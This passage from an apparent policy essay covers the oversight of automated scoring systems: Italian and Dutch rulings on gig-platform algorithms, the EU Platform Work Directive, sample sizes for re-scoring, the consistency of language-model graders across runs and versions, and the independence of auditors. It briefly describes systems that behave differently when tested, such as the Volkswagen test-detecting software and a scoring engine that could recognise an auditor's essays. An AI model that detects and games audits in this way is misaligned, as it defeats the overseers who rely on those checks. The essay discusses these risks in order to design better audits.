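Foodinho challenged the 2021 order in court, and the case was still open in December 2023. But after the second decision, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*, the company said it would not contest the required changes and would pay the fine at the reduced rate, which the decision set at half. It also obtained 90 more days for most of the changes. Counting from the date of the decision, it had to start the accuracy checks by mid-April 2025 and finish them by mid-July.

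LaPresse (2026) reported that Foodinho's general manager for Italy told a Milan court in January 2026 that the company had deleted its data on couriers' shifts. The deletions followed a decision of 19 May 2025 and instructions from the company's privacy officer. Four couriers were suing for recognition as employees and for back pay, and the judge had asked for documents on shifts and the incentive system. Foodinho said the data no longer existed because it had abolished the incentive system. The couriers' lawyers found this implausible because the data had been available in a similar case.

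The incentive system probably included the excellence score, which rewarded couriers with earlier access to shifts. If so, Foodinho scrapped the score at about the time it was supposed to be checking the score's accuracy, and deleted records that an outsider would need to re-score old cases. A regulator that orders an accuracy check should also specify which records the company must keep until the check is over, since privacy law gives companies good reasons not to keep personal data indefinitely. Neither Foodinho nor the authority appears to have published the results of any such check.

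Glovo has since changed how couriers get work. Its *Privacy Statement for Riders*, last updated in February 2026, describes a "free login" system in which couriers start and stop when they like, and it does not mention an excellence score. Software still chooses which deliveries to offer each courier and calculates the pay, but couriers can ask for a human review of either. The company keeps messages between couriers, customers and support staff for only 30 days, so a courier who waits longer may lose useful evidence.

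The dispute over automated management continued after the score ended. In a May 2026 statement, *GLOVO aumenta le tariffe*, the union USB objected that an algorithm still sets the value of each delivery and that couriers earn nothing while waiting. A Milan court had put Foodinho into receivership that February. Monaci reports in *Glovo, rider's situation improves* that the company agreed to raise pay and set up a supervisory body by the end of the year. The case is about pay and working conditions rather than scores.

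### Uber and Ola: what counts as human involvement

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with a similar claim of human oversight in three cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but Dutch companies handled their data.

In one case, Uber closed drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud. It said software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and specialists in Kraków then reviewed each case and made the decision. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found the human involvement was little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side first.

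European guidance that Garante Privacy quotes in its 2024 decision similarly says that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change an automated decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers meet this standard. If reviewers confirm 99% of the software's warnings, they may be approving them without thought, or the warnings may be very good. A platform could find out by mixing in old warnings it knows were wrong, much as English exam boards test examiners with pre-marked answers.

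The other two cases were about access to information. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile for its drivers and used them when allocating rides. Uber's software matched drivers with passengers and set fares. The court treated these as automated decisions with significant effects and ordered the companies to explain how the systems reached them. It rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold the explanation. In Houston, by contrast, the court let the software company keep its secrets and left it to the school district to stop using the scores.

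The drivers won information but not a re-score, and the information was slow to arrive. Uber maintained that people had decided to close the accounts. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying properly with the order to explain those decisions.

Two months later, the EU's highest court held in a credit-scoring case that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another company relies on it decisively. The ruling made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If a manager almost always suspends couriers whose scores fall below 2, the couriers could argue that the score itself was the automated decision.

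### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when software makes a decision alone, so companies can avoid it by showing that a person really took part. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) also covers decisions that software merely supports. Its rules on automated management apply to self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees, with some exceptions.

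#### Regular evaluations

A platform must evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions made or supported by its automated systems affect the people who work through it. It must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and include effects on working conditions and equal treatment where these apply.

The staff responsible need suitable training and the authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent more such decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

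The platform must give information on the evaluation to workers' representatives, and to individual workers and public authorities if they ask, but it doesn't have to publish it.

The directive requires an evaluation of the decisions' impact, which is different from testing whether the scores are right. A platform could report how many accounts it suspended in each age group without having anyone decide a sample of those cases again. Those counts could help reveal unequal treatment but would reveal little about random error.

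#### Explanation and review

Anyone affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation and discuss it with a contact person with the training and authority for the job. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

The worker can then ask for a review. The platform must reply in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible.

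These review rights don't cover "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation, who are broadly traders selling to consumers through an online marketplace. Some platforms may argue that their self-employed drivers are business users.

#### Experts

Workers' representatives can choose an expert to help them when a platform consults them about introducing or substantially changing an automated system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate.

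An expert's help could be very useful to people who have to judge a scoring formula without any training in statistics. But the directive provides the expert for these consultations and does not clearly extend the right to the evaluation held every two years, so representatives who want help there may have to negotiate for it.

Representatives of self-employed couriers have fewer rights. Where national law provides for such representatives, they can receive information on the evaluation and request reviews for the people they represent, but they have no right to take part in the evaluation or to have the platform pay for an expert. Foodinho treats its couriers as self-employed, so this gap could matter a great deal unless courts decide that they are employees. The directive makes such a ruling easier to obtain by requiring a platform that directs and controls its workers to prove that they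 are not employees.

### A suspended courier's calendar

Suppose Marta delivers food in a country that has copied the directive's deadlines word for word. In February 2027 her customer rating falls from 4.8 to 4.3 after three complaints about missing food. Another courier made those deliveries, but the app linked the complaints to Marta's account. Software recommends suspending her, and a manager agrees and suspends her immediately on Monday 1 March. On Thursday, Marta asks for a review.

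| Date in 2027 | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A person makes the decision, and Marta gets written reasons |
| As soon as reasonably possible | If she asks, the platform explains the decision, and a contact person discusses it with her |
| 4 March | The platform receives her request for a review |
| 15 March | The platform must have corrected the decision, if it violated her rights |
| 18 March | The platform must have replied to her request |

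The deadline for correcting the mistake is three days before the deadline for answering her, because the correction period runs from the original decision and the response period runs from her request. If she had asked on 20 March, the correction would already have been overdue. A sensible national law would add a deadline that runs from the end of the review.

The directive does not require the platform to reopen Marta's account while she waits. Monaci reports that Italian labour inspectors found Glovo couriers earned an average of €900 to €1,100 a month before tax. At that rate, waiting until 18 March would cost her roughly €500 to €600. She could claim compensation if the suspension violated her rights.

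Marta also has to show that the decision violated her rights, because the duty to correct doesn't cover decisions that are merely unfair or that a second manager would have made differently. She has a strong case because the GDPR requires companies to keep accurate personal data, and the complaints weren't about her. A courier whose food did arrive late, but who thinks suspension is too harsh, might only get a reply.

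If she had already lost shifts in February because of her rating, she could have asked for an explanation and review then, since the directive covers decisions about access to work. That might have exposed the mistake before the suspension.

The regular evaluation would probably come too late to help her. If the first two-year period began on 2 December 2026, the platform could wait until December 2028 to carry it out, 21 months after it suspended her. The evaluation would be more useful for finding out how many other couriers had been wrongly assigned complaints about someone else.

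### How national laws can differ

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to bring these rules into force. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't sue a private platform under the directive alone and must rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

Even laws that meet the deadline can differ. Each country can decide how often workers' representatives may call on an expert, whether self-employed couriers have representatives, and what penalties apply alongside data protection fines. It can let unions and employers agree on more detailed rules, and it can give workers stronger rights than the directive does.

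Since August 2022, Italy has required companies to tell workers how accurate their automated systems are and how they measure this. The EU's Platform Work Directive does not include accuracy in its list of required information. But a change in May 2023 limited the Italian rule to fully automated systems, while the directive also covers software that supports a human decision. In February 2024, Foodinho's notice to couriers still left out the accuracy figures.

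Spain's "Rider Law" seems to have had a more direct effect. According to AlgorithmWatch, Glovo reportedly removed its excellence score in Spain to comply with the law, and couriers could then refuse orders without a penalty.

### Objections from platforms and unions

Foodinho told the Italian authority that some standardisation was unavoidable, because it had signed contracts with 120,857 couriers since 2016. It also described cases where the software's evidence looks conclusive, such as an account that books shifts on two different days in less than a second. A human reviewer may have nothing to add in such a case.

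This is a reasonable argument against spending equal effort on every case, but evidence that seems clear can be wrong. Foodinho used facial recognition to check couriers' identities, and when a bug closed the app, the system recorded a failed check. The company suspended the checks in July 2022 because the bug could have led to unjustified blocks. A reviewer who looked only at the record would have seen a failure, but the courier could have reported that the app had crashed.

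Unions see the directive as a chance to change more than the review process. NIdiL's *Dossier Rider 2025* (2025) describes the directive's adoption into national law as a "historic opportunity" and calls for an end to false self-employment and to pay set by an algorithm for each delivery. A more accurate score would be a small improvement for couriers with those complaints.

The directive's main weakness as a check on scores is that the platform evaluates itself. It chooses the cases and the method, employs the evaluators and decides what to change. Glovo says it has an ethics committee and an internal team that studies how best to apply its algorithms. Such groups know the system well and may find faults that an outsider would miss. But the expert report that Foodinho submitted shows how easily a company can get a reassuring result by choosing which cases to examine. New York City, by contrast,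 bars employers from auditing their own hiring tools.

Data protection authorities can demand the evaluation and fine a platform that breaks the rules on automated management, up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Courts can order platforms to hand over evidence, including confidential information. But neither power helps if the evidence no longer exists, and the directive sets no minimum time for keeping scores or the records they are based on.

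Workers' representatives could use their part in the evaluation to ask for a random sample of suspensions, including unchallenged ones. People who had not seen the original outcomes could then decide those cases again. The directive doesn't require this, but it also doesn't define the representatives' involvement, so they have room to negotiate.

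## How many scores to re-check, how often, and which ones

The number of cases to re-check depends mainly on which fault the checkers are looking for, whether they are reviewing scores from an exam board or employer, or suspensions by a delivery platform. A few hundred re-scores can show that a scoring engine is clearly too harsh on average, but finding a rare fault, or unfairness to a small group, usually takes more.

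### Detecting a shift in the average

Suppose people blindly re-score a random sample of answers, and a checker subtracts each human score from the machine score. If the engine is neither harsh nor generous by human standards, the differences should average close to zero. The number of re-scores needed to detect a shift is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the machine–human differences and δ is the smallest shift worth finding. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the check an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ. For two possible shifts, the formula gives:

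- 0.1σ: 7.84 × 10² = 784 re-scores
- 0.05σ: 7.84 × 20² = 3,136 re-scores

Looking for a shift half as large takes four times as many re-scores, so it helps to decide in advance how small a shift matters. The customary limit of 0.15 on the standardized mean difference (SMD) is a possible starting point, but the version that Wilkens and colleagues describe uses the standard deviation of the human scores, not of the differences. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit allows a shift of 0.3 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that shift is 0.25σ, and 126 re-scores are enough to test for it.

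That limit may be too loose when there is a pass mark. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had a Google model grade the geometry paper of a Belgian entrance exam for civil engineering four times. The model's average was about 15.1 out of 40, compared with 16.2 from human graders. The gap is 0.12 of the spread of the human scores, so it is within the limit. But the human graders passed 163 of the 435 candidates, and the model can't have passed more than 151 in any run. (The human graders may have been too generous, of course.)

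The formula also leaves out differences in harshness among the human scorers. Suppose ten people share the 784 re-scores, and their harshness varies with a standard deviation of 0.2σ. The choice of scorers then adds an uncertainty of 0.2σ ÷ √10, or about 0.06σ, to the average difference. The choice of answers adds only σ ÷ √784, or about 0.04σ. Re-scoring more answers with the same ten people would reduce only the uncertainty from the choice of answers, so a large sample also needs many scorers.

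### Separate samples for each group

A sample that is large enough to check all pupils together is usually too small to check any one group. If 8% of pupils are still learning English, a random sample of 784 will contain about 63 of them. By the same formula, 63 re-scores can reliably detect only a shift of 0.35σ or more. If the engine under-scored these pupils by three times the shift the checkers would tolerate overall, the check would probably miss it.

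A random sample of everyone would need about 9,800 re-scores to include 784 English learners. Drawing a separate random sample from English learners would take only 784.

Showing that the engine treats one group worse than another takes even more re-scores, because both groups' averages are uncertain. To detect a gap of 0.1σ between two groups, a checker needs about 1,568 re-scores from each. Detecting drift of 0.1σ in the average difference since the last round also takes about 1,568 re-scores in each round.

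Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a checker tests ten groups and the engine is fair to all of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have a problem. A fresh sample from that group would usually show whether the problem is real.

### Rare faults

An engine can be accurate on average and still fail badly on a few answers. If a share p of all scores has some fault, the chance that a random sample of n scores includes none of the faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if people re-score 300 random answers and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%.

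Even a fault rate just under 1% would leave more than 7,000 people with a faulty score in a programme with 750,000 essays.

The same rule gives the sample size needed to catch a fault that affects a given share of scores. The fault in Massachusetts affected 0.19% of essays, so a 95% chance of including even one would have required about 1,600 random re-scores. The re-scorer must also recognise the faulty score. If half the faulty scores are only a point or two out, and so look like ordinary disagreement, the sample has to be twice as large. It helps to define a fault beforehand, for example as a gap of four points or more.

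The rule applies only to random samples. Three hundred clean cases that the operator picked are no evidence about the rest.

### Extra checks near a cut score

Small errors matter most near a cut score, so it makes sense to re-score more of the work there. But the results then need weighting, or they will exaggerate the overall error rate. In this invented example, an engine has scored 100,000 essays:

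| | Within a point of the pass mark | All other essays |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Re-scored at random | 1,000 (1 in 10) | 900 (1 in 100) |
| Pass or fail result differs | 250 | 9 |

Overall, the result differs for 259 of the 1,900 re-scored essays, or 13.6%. That figure is far too high as an estimate for all the essays, because more than half the sample came from the most doubtful tenth. To correct it, each essay near the pass mark counts for 10 essays and each of the others for 100:

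(250 × 10 + 9 × 100) ÷ 100,000 = 3.4%

An ordinary random sample of 1,900 essays would also give a fair overall estimate, but it would contain only about 190 near the pass mark.

Calculating the weights requires a record of each essay's chance of being selected, and that chance must be above zero. Weighting cannot make up for answers that had no chance of being selected, such as the automatic zeros in Texas.

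Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, chose answers to get the most improvement from a limited amount of human scoring. With people scoring 30% of the answers, accuracy rose by about 20% on average and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by about 26%. This is a good way to correct scores, but an outsider would still need a separate random sample to measure the engine's overall error, unless each answer's chance of selection is known.

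### Combining a few human scores with many machine scores

Sometimes the question is what the results would have been if people had scored everything. The human re-scores alone can answer this, but not very precisely. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use the machine scores as well. For an average, the estimate is

average machine score − average machine–human difference in the re-scored sample

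The first part comes from the many answers that only the machine scored, and the second corrects its bias. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²/n + s²/N)

where n is the number of re-scores, N is the number of answers with only a machine score, and s is the standard deviation of the machine scores.

Suppose an engine passes 68% of 100,000 pupils, and people re-score another 400 chosen at random. They pass 24 whom the engine failed and fail 8 whom it passed. People therefore pass 16 more of the 400 than the engine did, a difference of four percentage points. Adding this to the engine's 68% gives an estimated human pass rate of 72%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points either way. If people passed 292 of the 400 in total, their scores alone would have given an estimate of 73%, with a margin of 4.4 points. Getting that margin down to 2.8 without the machine scores would take about 1,000 re-scores.

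Detecting an error in the engine still requires the sample sizes above, because the four-point correction comes entirely from the 400 re-scores.

The method works best when the engine's scores correlate strongly with human scores. A variance formula in Song, Kluger and colleagues' *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) implies that machine scores help only if this correlation is above 0.5, assuming both sets of scores have the same spread and people re-score only a small share. The models in Sunkavalli's essay experiment had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so they would have added almost nothing. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) estimates how much weight to give the machine scores, and its developers found it "essentially never worse" than using the human scores alone. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the approach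 can do badly with very few human scores, and sets a minimum of 15.

The estimate can be unreliable if it uses answers the engine was trained on, as would happen with part of the Texas random sample. Song and colleagues show with data on house prices that the resulting margins of error are too narrow. The estimate can also be biased if the scores themselves influence which cases people re-score, as happens with challenges. None of the methods that Song and colleagues tested could remove this bias.

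### Repeat runs and new versions

How often to check scores depends on how quickly they can change. Recent studies of language models suggest that re-running the same version mostly changes individual scores, whereas a new version can shift nearly everyone's.

In the four runs of the Belgian geometry exam, the average score stayed between 15.09 and 15.18, and 49% of candidates got the same total every time. But 23 of the 435 candidates (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Their scores averaged 19.9 against a pass mark of 20, so chance decided the result only for borderline candidates.

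This system's scores were probably consistent partly because the model only judged whether each answer met a list of criteria, and ordinary software added up the points. Other systems have been less consistent. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a trial in which four OpenAI models each graded 23 students' homework five times. GPT-4.1 was fully consistent for 65% of students, but the newer GPT-5 was fully consistent for only 13%, and one student's score varied by five points.

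In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models, including some from late 2026, graded projects that other models had written. When a model graded the same project three times, its scores differed by almost four percentage points on average, and all three matched for only 12% of projects. A company that answered challenges by running the model again would therefore change many scores by chance.

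Version changes had much larger effects. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of research papers. On random samples of 183 and 60 submissions, the share the models would accept fell by 52 and 53 percentage points from the earlier version to the later one. Running the same version again changed the verdict on five papers at most.

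A new version can also stop distinguishing good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when a research team replaced one version of the model Mistral Small with the next, the new version gave 93% of research proposals the same score. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed. If that score had been close to the old average, checking the average would not have revealed the problem. Checkers should therefore also compare the spread of scores and the ranking of people.

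### Fixed dates or update triggers

Checking scores whenever the model changes catches a harmful update at once, or before anyone gets a score from it. But this depends on the operator knowing about the update and telling the checkers, and it misses changes in the people being scored, such as when they start memorising a new set of answers.

*Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) shows that updates can be hard to detect from outside. Two AI tools classified the same 12 maths tasks twice, seven weeks apart. Coteach became less accurate, but its maker doesn't publish version information, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an update was the cause. Gemini, which had a known update, got about as many tasks right as before, but not the same ones. Twelve tasks are too few to measure either tool's accuracy well, but using more tasks wouldn't have made it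 easier to know what had changed.

Checks on fixed dates don't need the operator to disclose anything, but they leave gaps. If an engine scores 10,000 essays a week and a fault begins at a random time, the average number of faulty scores before the next check, assuming the fault affects every essay, is

- 65,000 with a check every 13 weeks;
- 260,000 with a yearly check;
- 520,000 with a check every two years, the longest gap the EU directive allows platforms.

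It therefore makes sense to combine the two, with frequent cheap checks and less frequent expensive ones. Running a fixed set of old answers through the engine is cheap because it needs no new human scores. It also needs fewer answers, since two versions of an engine usually agree with each other better than either agrees with people. In Sunkavalli's experiment, the change in an essay's score between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points out of 1,000. For the differences between a model and the human reference, the figure was roughly 150 to 180. The smallest version change moved the average by 19 points. To detect a shift of that size, the formula gives 48 essays if σ is 47, but about 560 if σ is 160. (Sunkavalli suggests about 100 old essays, which gave a 99% chance of detection.)

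A programme of that size might use a schedule like this:

| When | Check | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | The engine re-scores 100 old answers | Software changes that nobody announced |
| Before using a new version | The same check, and a comparison with human scores | Harmful updates |
| Every 13 weeks | People blindly re-score at least 784 recent answers, with extra samples for groups | Shifts in the average, unequal error and changes in how people write |

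The second check can also help correct score shifts between versions. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version to match 100 human-scored essays, the 133-point drop from the largest version change shrank to almost zero, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of trials.

Weekly checks need a stricter standard for raising an alarm. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, an engine that never changed would still set off two or three false alarms a year. Replacing 1.96 with 2.58 in the formula cuts the rate to 1%, or about one false alarm every two years, but requires 50% more answers.

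The test must also run the engine the way it normally runs. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that a model graded coursework differently when earlier submissions stayed in its chat history. The consistency between these grades and those the same model gave to each submission separately was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect. If the live system keeps a history, a test that feeds it each old essay separately won't measure how it scores in normal use.

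### Announced and unannounced checks

An operator that knows when a check is coming can prepare for it. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from hospitals, because inspectors have visited them both with and without warning.

In the United States, the Joint Commission inspects hospitals without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 older and disabled patients admitted during inspection weeks with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. It covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

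Within 30 days, 7.03% of the first group and 7.21% of the second had died. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused this gap, they prevented about 290 deaths. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. To check whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the changes they found with shuffled dates.

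The researchers found no significant change in the number of admissions or in the safety measures they tracked, such as certain infections. They suggested that staff were simply more vigilant while inspectors were around, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article on the study.

So the inspectors did not see an ordinary week even though the visit was unannounced, because staff knew about it once it began. An inspection that finds good care during such a week may slightly overstate the care patients usually get.

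*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether surprise visits find more problems. It randomly assigned 12 Danish hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. All 23 expected inspectors on a known date, but the unannounced group was visited about three months early. Across 16,202 measurements, the hospitals with surprise visits met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be chance.

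This is weak evidence that warning hospitals makes no difference. The researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and wouldn't affect accreditation, so hospitals had little reason to prepare. The confidence interval also allows for a gap of up to 2.5 points, which would be large given that hospitals were failing only about 4% of the standards. An earlier Australian pilot suggested that more organisations would fail with short notice. After a further trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

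#### How far the hospital evidence applies to scoring

The hospital results apply mainly to the people who work with a scoring engine, because an auditor's presence doesn't change how the engine scores. Staff who review suspensions and people who score the engine's low-confidence answers may work more carefully during an audit. Managers may delay a risky update until the auditors have left. The American study makes such effects plausible but can't show how large they would be.

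Software can still behave differently in a test if someone designs it to. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A scoring company could do the same if it knew which essays came from the auditor.

An engine may also do better in a test than in real use, without anyone intending it, because the test material is unlike real work. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four language models grade 224 real answers from high school maths exams and 224 answers that other models had written to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro gave the expert's exact score to 68% of the model-written answers but only 38% of the real ones. On 50 of the real answers, a second person matched the expert 82% of the time. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but an audit that used only model-written answers would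 have made Gemini 3 Pro look nearly twice as accurate as it was on real ones.

Auditors of automated scores have an advantage over hospital inspectors because they can examine work that was finished before anyone knew about the check. An auditor can announce the method and dates, then draw the sample from scores that people have already received. If the operator can't alter the records, it has no chance to improve those scores. Where auditors need to test the live system, they should submit real answers by the same route as everyone else's.

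### Challenges drawn at random

Blind re-scoring is poor at catching errors in the records themselves, however many cases are re-scored. If the app linked another courier's complaints to Marta's account, for example, a re-scorer who sees only her record will probably repeat the mistake. Marta could spot it, but people who challenge their scores are not a random sample. One solution is to pick people at random and help them check their records.

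The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this with credit reports, the files that lenders use to judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan. It sent the results to Congress in December 2012, and the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the method:

1. The three national credit agencies supplied a large random sample of consumers, and researchers invited some of them to take part. People with low credit scores were less likely to accept, so the researchers sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25.
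2. A researcher went through all three of each participant's credit reports with them by phone.
3. If they found a possible error that could affect a credit score, the researcher drafted a letter disputing it. The participant signed the letter and sent it to the agency in the usual way. Nothing in it revealed that the sender was part of a study.
4. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports and compared them with the old ones.

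| Result | Participants | Share of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one possible error that mattered | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

Of the 129 people whose scores changed, 120 had an increase and nine a decrease. More than half of the changes were smaller than 20 points. The last row is probably the most important, because those 52 people might have got a cheaper loan. The margin of error on that 5% is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

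Ordinary complaint records would have shown that 79% of the people who disputed something got a change, but not how many others had checked and found nothing wrong.

The figures have limits too. Only 2% of the people invited from the lowest band of credit scores accepted, compared with about 7% from one of the highest, and those who accepted may have had more reason to suspect a mistake. The FTC also counted an error as confirmed if the agency changed the report. That leaves out any real errors the agencies refused to correct, and may include changes they made without good evidence.

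For the follow-up study of these refusals in the 2015 report, researchers reached 121 of the 179 people who still had an unresolved dispute. By then 37 accepted that the original information was right, but 84 still thought at least one item was wrong, and half of those 84 had decided to give up. Forty per cent of the 121 said the agency had never told them the outcome. The researchers also obtained new reports for 202 of the people whose reports had changed, and found that old negative information had reappeared for only two.

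The study therefore tested the dispute process as well as the reports. An outsider could do the same for couriers or job applicants by picking people at random, showing them their scores and the data used to produce them, and helping them submit any challenge through the normal channel. The reviewers shouldn't know which challenges belong to the study. Because people are less likely to report mistakes in their favour, someone should also blindly re-score every participant's work.

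Recruitment may be the hardest part. At the response rates in the FTC study, recruiting 1,000 participants would take between 15,000 and 45,000 invitations, which is more people than many platforms have. Paying couriers for the hour it takes to check their records would probably reduce the number of invitations needed.

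## Who should appoint, pay and supervise the checkers

A well-chosen sample is of little use if the person checking it has a reason to find no problems. Employers covered by New York City's hiring law choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. An auditor can help a client without lying, just by accepting old data or a convenient method. Some of the best evidence on the effect of this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits.

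### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 joined the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The new system had four parts:

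1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

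Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The first three changes started together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. An exam agency that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller benefit.

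#### What carries over to scoring

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. A regulator could hire auditors with money from a levy on exam boards, employers or platforms, and decide who checks whom.

Repeat checks would in one way be easier than in Gujarat, because an essay stays the same between checks, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. If an auditor submits 50 reports, five of them false, and the regulator repeats ten of the audits at random, the regulator has a 69% chance of catching at least one false report. An auditor who could lose all future work if caught would have good reason not to take that risk.

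A regulator checking an auditor would have to compare average scores instead of single essays, because a second score doesn't settle which score was right. If a second panel re-scored 200 essays that the auditor's panel had scored, the regulator could usually detect a difference in harshness of about 0.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two panels' scores for the same essay.

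The bonus is riskier to copy. Scorers who earn more by matching a colleague may avoid very high and very low scores, even for essays that deserve them. It would be better to base a bonus on essays whose scores senior examiners have already agreed on, like the "seeds" in English exams.

Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution against legal limits and reported to a regulator that could punish the plant. New York City's law sets no passing mark for hiring tools, so even honest audits might change little.

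Random assignment works only if there are enough auditors without ties to the companies they check. Essay scoring is a small industry, and the same testing company may work for one state while bidding for a contract in another. A regulator might have to recruit universities or retired examiners as auditors.

### Proposals for auditing algorithms

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, drew on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation to propose a system for algorithms. They were mainly interested in third parties with no contract with the audited company, such as journalists and academics. These auditors can choose awkward questions, but the company may refuse them data or threaten to sue. The proposal has four main parts:

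- Access: auditors need a legal route to the data and systems, and protection from retaliation.
- Accreditation: an outside body should check auditors' skills and independence.
- An oversight board: it should set standards and supervise the auditors, as a US board has done for the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.
- Action after the audit: someone should publish the findings and make sure the company responds to them.

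They also wanted a national system for reporting incidents, which would help auditors decide where to look. After the Lowell teacher's complaint, such a system could have alerted Rhode Island, which used the same tests and scoring engine as Massachusetts, and any other state using the engine.

Raji and colleagues concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable. New York City's experience since then supports that conclusion, because the city required audits but did not guarantee auditors access or require employers to fix anything.

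The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, reached similar conclusions in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024. The report recommended that federal agencies use existing powers, or seek new ones, to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems where needed. It also recommended guidelines for auditors, better access for outside researchers, a national register of high-risk systems and a database of incidents. The NTIA could not impose any of this on private companies. Its approach is more flexible than a yearly audit for everybody, but it depends on each agency's willingness to act.

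#### California's auditor laws

In September 2026, California adopted parts of this approach in two laws. Senate Bill 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors approved by a state agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for approving auditors and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

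The company under assessment can still choose and pay the auditor. The fee must be at a reasonable market rate and may not depend on the result. These rules bar a company from paying more for a favorable result, but they wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor could want next year's contract even if this year's fee was fixed. The law doesn't require any company to hire an auditor.

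California's Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters describes a version that bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that the bill also lets the public report misconduct by auditors. That could help if, for example, a job applicant or researcher noticed that an audit had used random numbers as scores.

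### "Effective challenge" in US banks

Banks use models for decisions such as who gets a loan. US regulators have long wanted people other than a model's developers to test it. They call this "effective challenge", meaning a critical examination of the model rather than a request to review one person's score.

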